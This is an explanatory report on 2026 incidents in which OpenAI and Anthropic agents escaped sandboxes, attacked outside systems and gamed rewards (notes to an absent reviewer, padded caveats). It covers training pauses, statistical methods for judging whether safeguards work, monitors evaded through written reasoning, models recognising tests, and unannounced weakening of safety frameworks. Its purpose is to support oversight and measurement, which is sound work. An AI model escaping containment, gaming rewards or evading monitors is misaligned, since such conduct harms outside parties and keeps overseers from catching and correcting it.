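The trial also covered only one kind of use. OpenAI published the trial's good results on the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in cyber evaluations, where OpenAI had much less monitoring. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had the protections it needed but had not turned them on for those evaluations.

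OpenAI based another test on the attack. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents had been running, and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never targeted them.

A developer that trains a model to avoid a known failure and then tests for that same failure may mostly learn that the model recognises the test. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how the decoy test related to training and to the incident. The revised card also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer can get a fairer result by keeping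 some past incidents out of training and using them only for testing.

### Stopping the work

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mostly stopped work first and tested afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped using its most capable models in research runs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

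More pauses followed in reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Anthropic stopped parts of its own training in 2026, once before its incidents came to light and once after.

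| What stopped | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Tougher research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs to test the safeguards |
| Anthropic: all changes to its production RL environments | About a month, from April | An overhaul of the system, and new certification for every repaired environment |
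| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | A new classifier, and for some environments a manual review or an updated classifier |

OpenAI used the time to separate research work from the internet more thoroughly. It designed the new controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to get online. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges.

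Monitoring now covers all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and any use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good example of deciding in advance what will stop an activity, because uncertainty leads to a pause. In June, by contrast, on-call staff saw agents misusing the package service and let the run continue.

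OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the figure as an extra 20% burden on aspects of training. The figure can't be read as a 20% increase across the whole company, because OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors.

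OpenAI did not say how much the pauses cost, but said that the security work had been very expensive and had delayed frontier research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### Small steps or a full stop

A small trial shows what a change does, because the developer can compare the work it affects with similar work that continues as before. During a full stop, there is nothing to compare. Incidents fall to zero because the agents aren't running, whether or not the new safeguards are any good, so the developer can only start to learn whether the safeguards work when the agents resume.

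A stop is more useful for finding faults that have built up while everyone was busy. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated them only after repair. Trying one improvement at a time would probably have left many of these environments in use for months. The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it was less drastic than halting all training.

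One drawback of a stop is that it interrupts useful work along with dangerous work. OpenAI had to move its safety and alignment research to the new environments before the research could continue, and gave that work priority. In its spring security effort, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers and paused development of most new features.

Correcting a problem can take much less work if the developer notices it early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, it had detected a similar tendency only late in training.

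The two approaches work well together when a company stops the risky work and then restarts it in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in the summer of 2026. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL but still had some high-risk environments paused. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Developers need to set conditions for a restart in advance, as they do for a trial, because the pressure to resume grows with every week of delay. Anthropic says it set strict exit criteria for each team in its spring security effort and that most teams had met them by early summer, but it did not publish the criteria. On August 18 OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run, and it went ahead ten days later. It described the new security requirements in general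 terms but did not say what results it had required from the smaller runs. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those runs met a fixed standard, though the evidence may well have been good.

### When a live trial is too dangerous

Hospital teams start small because a bad idea tried on one patient can usually harm only that patient. A small trial of a capable AI agent does not limit harm in the same way. Anthropic's break-ins came from a handful of test runs, so even a trial covering a tiny share of runs can seriously harm outsiders.

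A live trial is a poor choice if a single failure could do irreversible harm, or if the developer would find out too late to step in. OpenAI could recover fairly easily from the GPT-4o failure because it saw the problem within days and still had the old version, although the rollback couldn't undo whatever people had done on the model's advice. A company working with agents that can hack may not know that they have escaped. It should stop the work and use safer tests first, such as old records, decoys, simulated systems and smaller training runs.

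OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so OpenAI may not run one unprotected to see what happens. But the rule would not have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not rated any of them Critical. A developer also has to consider where a model is running, what it can reach and how quickly someone would notice a failure.

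Trying out a monitor during training carries the further risk that the model will learn to evade it if the model loses reward when the monitor catches bad behaviour. Anthropic modified its new classifier before using it in RL to avoid giving the model this incentive. If a trial counted only alerts, developers could easily mistake evasion for success, since both would reduce the number of alerts.

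Safer tests will still miss things. Anthropic says it is still difficult to reliably identify the most concerning behaviour before release, even with the evaluations it added after its incidents. In September, an OpenAI model reached the internet from a training run after the company had tightened its isolation. The isolation evidently still had a gap, which OpenAI found quickly because it had not relied on isolation alone.

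## Measuring whether a change worked

Once a change is in daily use, it is hard for a developer to tell whether it has reduced incidents. Serious incidents are rare, so the count can fall by chance. The developer has often replaced the model or changed several safeguards at the same time, and any of these could have caused the fall. A better monitor also finds incidents that the old one would have missed, so the count can rise even as the work gets safer.

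In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model's hacking skills in environments that should have no internet connection. In 2,000 runs, it records six in which the model got online because somebody had misconfigured the environment. It then adds a check on the environments and records one such run in the next 2,000. The rate of recorded incidents, meaning those that people noticed, has fallen from 0.30% to 0.05% of runs.

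### Whether it could be luck

If the new check did nothing, each of the seven incidents was as likely to fall in the second period as in the first, because the developer made the same number of runs in both. There are then 128 equally likely ways to divide the incidents between the two periods. One puts no incidents in the second period, and seven put exactly one there. Luck alone would therefore produce a split at least this favourable 8 times in 128, or about 6% of the time.

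This figure is one-sided because it counts only outcomes that favour the check. Including equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles it to 12.5%. Neither figure is the probability that the check is useless, which also depends on how likely the check was to work in the first place. Looking for open connections is a sensible way to prevent this kind of incident.

The calculation treats the seven incidents as unrelated, which may be wrong. Of the six runs behind Anthropic's first three break-ins, for example, four were repeats of one exercise. If the six invented runs came from only three faulty environments, the split is really three to one, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 5 times in 16 (31%).

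### What a clean record allows

Even if the developer had recorded no incidents in the second period, the problem might have remained. If the true rate is p, the chance of recording no incidents in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 2,000 runs, 3/n is 0.15%, so a clean record would still be compatible with a true rate half the old recorded one.

Drug researchers use this limit to work out what a study could show. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, aimed for 1,250 patients because its planners thought they could recruit that many within two years. They calculated that if none of those patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and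 how many patients they followed and for how long.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by its long-running model, but did not say how many sessions the report covered. Finding none in 300 sessions would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1%, while finding none in 30,000 would lower that limit to 0.01%.

Reviewers rely on clean records too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of that model. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR, but a clean record shows only that nobody noticed an incident.

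### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Researchers usually plan a comparison so that they have a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the two-sided 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for if it exists (80% power). The number of runs needed on each side is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match those two choices.

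To show that the check had halved the rate from 0.30% to 0.15%, the hypothetical developer would need about 15,600 runs before the change and 15,600 after it. At 2,000 runs a month, that would take nearly eight months on each side. Showing a larger drop, from 0.30% to 0.05%, would take only about 4,400 runs on each side.

Real incidents can be much rarer. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006, a rate of about 0.004%. Showing that a safeguard had halved that rate would take about 1.1 million runs with the safeguard and as many without it. Developers will seldom be able to prove that a safeguard works by counting incidents this rare, so they will need other evidence.

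### Other things that changed

Even with enough runs, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new check from the effects of everything else that changed in between. The most important other change is usually a new model. If the invented developer switched models between the two periods, the new one may stop when it can't reach its target, where the old one would have looked for a way out. Incidents would then fall even if just as many environments had open connections. A more persistent model could instead increase incidents and make a useful check look ineffective.

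Anthropic has published figures that show how large the effect of the model can be. It ran several models through a simulated hacking exercise that they could not solve within the rules, with 150 runs either in total or for each model (Anthropic's wording is ambiguous). Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If a company had introduced a useless safeguard when it switched from Mythos 5 to Opus 5, harmful conduct could still have fallen by more than half. The gap between 31% and 33% is too small to show a difference between the models, because chance could produce a gap of ten points even with 150 runs for each model.

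Developers also tend to introduce several safeguards at once, as OpenAI did when it restored access to its long-running model. Anthropic introduced most of the measures described in its August 2026 post within about a month, so a later fall in incidents won't show which of them was responsible.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The second version left out some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so it could have been either noise or a real effect. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

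Timing can also make a change look more effective than it was. Developers often introduce a check after an unusually bad period, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. If the invented developer's long-run average is three incidents per 2,000 runs, the six that prompted the new check were partly bad luck, and some of the later improvement is a return to that average.

### When better detection raises the count

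If the true rate in the invented example stays at 0.30% but the developer improves its monitors to catch 90% of incidents instead of 50%, the recorded rate rises from 0.15% to 0.27%. An outsider would see recorded incidents nearly double even though the true rate hadn't changed. Better detection can also hide a real drop in incidents. If the true rate fell by 44%, to about 0.17%, while the monitors improved by the same amount, the recorded rate would stay at 0.15%.

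In hospitals, too, the number of recorded problems depends on how they are recorded. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a comparison of three ways of recording problems in 211 operations. Observers in the room reported 65 problems per 100 operations, handwritten cards yielded seven, and the electronic reporting system yielded one. A hospital that replaced its electronic system with observers would record 65 times as many problems, even if its operations were just as safe as before. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits had higher recorded infection rates.

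The same caution applies when comparing AI developers. A company that reports ten incidents after improving its monitors may well be safer than a competitor that reports none. To compare them, an outsider would need to know how much each company ran its AI systems and what share of incidents each was likely to catch.

### Estimating what nobody found

A developer can estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search the same records independently. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife surveys, in which researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

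Say the invented developer has two teams search a larger archive of old runs. One finds 12 incidents, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of the incidents. Its 10 incidents are then about half of the total, so the total is about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. The teams together found 16 different incidents, so they have probably missed about four.

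Estimates from such small numbers are rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which used the method to count unreported cases of the disease, corrects for small samples with Chapman's formula. For the invented figures, the formula gives (13 × 11) / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 incidents, with a 95% range of about 14 to 25. The teams already know of 16, so they may have missed anywhere from none to nine.

The bigger danger is that both teams miss the same kind of incident. Suppose they both search the logs for web addresses, and another ten incidents left none. The teams would still find 12 and 10 with six in common, and the formula would still give 20. The true total would be 30, and the teams would have missed 14 incidents instead of four. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some incidents are easy to spot, because both teams will find those. It is too high if each team avoids searching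 where the other does, because the overlap shrinks. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, warns that researchers can't directly test whether their sources are independent.

Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and its second found the same three plus one more. From these counts, Chapman's formula estimates a total of four, with no margin of error. That certainty is false because both searches looked for signs of internet access, and Anthropic already knew about all four break-ins when it ran the second.

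Another option is to read a random sample of the records that a search rejected. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of fault in AI software, did this after filtering a large collection of bug reports. Two people read 600 of the rejected reports without seeing the model's decisions and found four that belonged in the study. The study estimated that the full set of rejected reports contained 45 missed faults, with a range of 14 to 111.

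This avoids two independent searches, but it works poorly when incidents are extremely rare. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search passed over about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 600 of those and found nothing, the rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three, which would mean more than two million missed cases.

### Designs that give better evidence

The invented developer could have introduced its check in a randomly chosen half of its teams first and compared the two halves over the same weeks. Both halves would use the same models and receive the same other changes. Random choice is important because the most careful teams are likely to volunteer first. Incidents would still be rare, though. With 1,000 runs in each half, the developer would expect only about three in the half without the check. Teams may also share environments, so a repair made for one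 protects another and hides some of the check's benefit. If the danger is serious, the developer shouldn't leave half its teams exposed to get a better measurement.

A developer can measure detection more directly by planting test cases. For example, it could set up 50 environments with open connections that lead only to a simulated internet, and count how many the check finds. If it finds 45, the detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. Dividing a recorded rate of 0.27% by 0.9 gives an estimated true rate of 0.30%. But people can only plant faults they have thought of. The open connection at Irregular came from a misunderstanding between two companies, and an engineer who had thought of that fault would probably have fixed it.

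A detection rate can also vary greatly between kinds of cases. When Anthropic ran its after-the-event monitor on the recorded incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. With Mythos 5's written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. An average over all the incidents would have hidden the monitor's main weakness, which was that a model's written reasoning could keep it from raising an alert.

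To separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of a new model, a developer can run an older model on the same tasks with the old safeguards and then the new ones. Anthropic used a similar comparison to study training. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of tasks that taught appropriate boundaries. In simulated tests, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two generations of products, because both versions had the same starting point. However, results from an older model can become outdated, since a newer model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the older one.

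Leading indicators are measures that should change before the number of serious incidents does. The invented developer could count the open connections it finds before each run, whether or not a model would have used them. If these turn up in 2% of runs, showing a fall to 1% takes about 2,300 runs on each side of the comparison, compared with 15,600 for the incidents themselves. The count helps only if fewer open connections lead to fewer incidents.

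Time to respond is another useful indicator, but staff can improve it by closing alerts too quickly. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, and a fast dismissal would look like a good response time. Time to detect is also misleading, because a developer can calculate it only for incidents it has found. The January break-in took about seven months to find, so until August it would have been missing from Anthropic's average, making detection look faster than it was.

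Finally, a developer should choose its measures before it sees the results, as the planning step of the plan-do-study-act cycle requires. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures of a change that did nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The developer should also decide in advance how long the comparison will run, so that it isn't tempted to stop after a good month. But a measure chosen in advance can still be the wrong one. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update with a measure of user approval, which was the wrong thing to measure regardless of when the company chose it.

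### Tests that models recognise

Most of the evidence a developer can collect quickly comes from simulations, and models can often detect that they are in one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, points out that this can skew results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

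Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise had the second problem. Whenever a model did severe harm, its written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did less harm than Mythos 5 partly because they were less likely to decide they were in a simulation, and partly because they behaved better when they did. Only the better behaviour would reduce the harm if a model again mistook the real internet for a simulation.

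A developer can at least measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways. Researchers can count how often the model mentions a test without prompting, or they can ask it to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. If either rate differs a lot between two models, a comparison of their conduct is much weaker. Some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of these tests involve high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do in real life.

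It is less clear how much recognising a test affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Other research it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often. That seems the right decision for an evaluator that can't establish whether the model was acting on its suspicion.

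Planted faults avoid the problem when they test only a check on the network, because the model's behaviour plays no part in the result.

### The minimum a developer would have to publish

Public records of AI incidents rarely support any of these calculations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, can't be used to estimate rates or rank companies, because public disclosures don't include how much the agents ran. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined evaluations and incident reports and found none with enough detail to estimate the risk of losing control as a run goes on. It proposes recording every attempt, including those that ended because the agent ran out of budget, and labeling attempts that share a task.

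A developer could publish much less than that and still let an outsider repeat the main calculations.

| What to publish | In the invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of activity in each period | 2,000 runs before and 2,000 after, with their typical length | Calculating rates and the limit after a clean record |
| Incidents in each period, with a fixed definition | Six runs and one run, and how many separate environments they came from | Testing whether luck could explain the difference |
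| Detection rate in each period | Planted faults found, out of those planted | Separating more incidents from better detection |
| Results of independent searches | 12 and 10 incidents, six in common, and how each team searched | Estimating missed incidents and judging shared blind spots |
| Other changes, with dates | New models and other safeguards | Judging what else could explain the result |
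| Measures and targets set beforehand | The incident rate, and the fall the developer expected | Checking that the developer didn't pick a favourable result afterwards |

For results from simulations, the developer would also need to publish how often the model recognised the test.

The length of the runs can matter as much as their number. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which gave the models a lot of time to find a way out. If the invented developer's later runs were half as long as its earlier ones, chance alone would produce a six-to-one split or better about 26% of the time, instead of 6%.

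Anthropic's July post comes fairly close to this minimum for the period before its new safeguards. It gives the number of runs reviewed, the number that led to a break-in and how many of those affected the same organisation. Its August post gives no matching figures for the period afterwards. An outsider can therefore calculate a recorded rate for the earlier period but can't tell from these posts whether it has fallen.

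## Rewriting the published safety framework

A new safeguard usually begins as a working practice, which a developer can introduce and later drop without announcing either. Adding the safeguard to a published framework makes it harder to drop, because outsiders can then hold the company to it. But developers also revise their frameworks, and their summaries of the revisions often omit changes. Readers have to compare the old and new versions to learn what a company still promises.

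### How a practice becomes policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

Few everyday safeguards reach the policy this way. Version 3.4 doesn't mention sandboxes, for example, although badly sealed ones led to Anthropic's 2026 break-ins. Anthropic covers them in its risk reports instead. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on sandboxing in training and evaluations. Once a risk report describes a safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic to keep to that description or report any noteworthy departure from it. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly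 increase the risk.

This gives everyday practices some of the force of policy without a board vote. But the public could learn of a weakened safeguard months later, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and will generally disclose departures in the next one.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It built the early ones around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model was going to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

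The table below sorts the main changes by direction. It draws on Anthropic's changelog and, for version 3.0, on *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified, or direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Less specific rules for tests and safeguards; signs of autonomy prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards | Which attackers ASL-3 security must stop |
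| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap; sabotage by AI as a risk category | No pause commitment; stronger future security only a recommendation to the industry; lower AI research threshold removed | |
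| 3.1, April 2026 | | | Meaning of the AI research threshold; Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for updates between risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that a redaction exists | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; reports can be up to 30 days out of date | AI research threshold again; reviewers can each take different sections |

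Several versions became stricter in some ways and looser in others, so it means little to call a whole version stricter or looser. Anthropic also doesn't always make clear in its notes which way a change went. For version 3.3, it said it had revised the weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", but a reader can't tell from that whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous to cross it.

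The timing of a revision can matter as much as its wording. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into use, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic could have met the stricter standard, but because the company made the change just as it had to start meeting the standard, outsiders have reason to ask whether it would have done the same a year earlier.

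### One threshold through five revisions

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its safety framework and split it into two in version 2.1. A model reached the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had mitigated them.

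On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that, in its judgement, Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the lower threshold in version 3.0 of the framework.

Anthropic appears to have dropped a rule just before it would have applied, but it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, whether or not the model reached the threshold. It published a report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its judgement. Version 3.0 then required regular risk reports. Williams and Freund think these may contain some of the analysis that an affirmative case would have included, though Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case.

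Anthropic then found it hard to define the threshold that remained. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself, and version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubled progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

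Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the pace of progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The second test would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace steady.

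Other duties depend on this definition. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version is significantly redacted. Narrowing the definition would also narrow that duty, even if the section on outside review stayed the same.

### A roadmap that the company grades itself

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap with version 3.0. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly. It can change a goal but promises to try not to make one less ambitious simply because it can't meet it.

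By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had marked two goals as complete. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these before it has made anything safer. Anthropic replaced the research launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be more informative.

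Anthropic pays members of the public bounties for reporting jailbreaks. In February it set a more demanding goal, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all of those people combined, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The company could have failed this goal, and it had said beforehand how it would judge the result. But it ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and the bounties in the comparison tested its biological weapons classifiers, while the goal had also covered chemical weapons.

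Anthropic moves completed goals to an archive with their original wording and target dates, so outsiders can at least check a claimed success against the original goal. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still chooses the goals, judges the progress and decides what to redact. They suggest the company could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the roadmap, which would be easier to verify than a stated ambition.

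Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Before its break-ins came to light, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records. Completing this plan would probably improve safety more than most of the wording changes in the table.

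### Counting changes that developers leave out

The history above depends heavily on Anthropic's own notes, which may be incomplete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much a reader would miss by relying on notes like these. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions.

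Zhu traced twelve pairs in full. For eight of them, the developer had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The other four were revisions by xAI, which published no account of them. Zhu left out five pairs because Anthropic had published a redline for each, a marked-up copy that shows every change to the text. Zhu did not trace two other pairs either.

For each pair, the method was as follows:

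1. List the commitments in the old version. A commitment is any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may".
2. Find each commitment's counterpart in the new version, and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Then list any new commitments.
3. Decide whether each change is material, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose or what consequence follows.
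4. Check each material change against the developer's account. A change counts as announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. It is silent if the account doesn't identify it even that far.

This produced 710 coded commitments. Zhu then calculated the share of silent changes in two ways. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't.

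When Anthropic revised its safety framework from version 2.2 to 3.0, for example, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate). Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

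Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not announce the change. It also moved its commitment to security audits into a separate compliance document, but the account of the changes never connected that document to the commitment. Previously, a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements triggered a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic announced the new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped this trigger.

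| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
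| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Developers also weakened commitments more often than they strengthened them. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers that published an account of their changes did not mention 70% of these, on the strict reading, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0 it removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta replaced its framework file in early 2025 but kept the same version number, 1.1, even though the new text no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

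Redlines would solve part of this problem. Anthropic has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the changes in version 3.1, which Anthropic had described as mostly clarifications, and found four weakened commitments and one new one. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic announced only three in its written notes. It said there that it had changed how it uses staff feedback on risk reports, but not whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. It did not mention that it had also changed which unreleased models the reports must cover. But redlines also show trivial edits, so readers have to work out which changes matter.

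### How far to trust the count

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the rules, settled the disputed cases and held the hypothesis being tested. Every other coder was a language model. A Claude model helped with the first pass and later repeated it three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any repeat disagreed, and fresh copies of the model then coded those rows again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, and Zhu did not compare them with another company's models.

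The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, the last two models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced", which can be difficult to decide. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances, and its announcement never mentioned deletion. Zhu still coded the change as announced because Anthropic had said it was giving up unilateral commitments of this general kind.

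The strict rate was 67% before Zhu re-examined the coding of the disputed rows, and it changed fairly little afterward. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so 30% is not a reliable minimum.

The results also depend on how finely the coder splits the text. If a developer changes a sentence containing three commitments without mentioning the change, that counts as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted sections of a document instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

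The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, most of which probably required more of the developer. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The overall balance is hard to state in one number, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't cancel out a lost promise to pause. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they were weakened in some ways and strengthened in others, although leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%.

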